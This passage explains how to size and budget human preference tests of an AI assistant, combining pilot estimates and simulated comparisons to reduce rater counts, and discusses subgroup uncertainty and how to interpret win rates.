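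The pilot also provides estimates of ρ and λ. If the estimate of ρ is 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.63, so the team should plan for 0.34. At that value, adding ten simulated comparisons for every human one reduces the number of people needed from 784 to about 700. Taking λ from the pilot avoids the overly narrow intervals that Emmenegger and colleagues warn about. The main study should also use new people, because the finalist may have won the pilot partly by luck.

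The correction reduces the number of people needed by only 84, which saves about $7 if a human answer costs $1 and a simulated one costs 1 cent. The screening saves far more, because testing all eight methods on people would take 6,272 comparisons and this plan takes 1,000. But the screening may discard the best method, with a risk of about 10% for each simulator if both perform like the ones in the first table.

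Human tests of short answers are cheap enough that few teams have a reason to skip them. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 to have crowdworkers judge one system on 805 instructions, slightly more than the 784 comparisons needed here. Human tests of long conversations cost much more, so the correction could save enough to cover its own cost.

Seven hundred people are enough for an overall result but not for results on small groups. If a tenth of them speak a particular dialect, the assistant's win rate with those 70 people will be uncertain by about 12 points either way. A team worried about this group should recruit more of its members and weight the overall result so that the extra recruits don't skew it.

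The overall win rate will be uncertain by about 3.5 points. If the new method wins 56% of comparisons, the team can adopt it. If it wins 52%, it may be slightly better or slightly worse than the current method. Confirming a true gain of 2 points would take thousands more comparisons, and the team wanted a gain of at least 5 points, so it should probably spend the money on another method.
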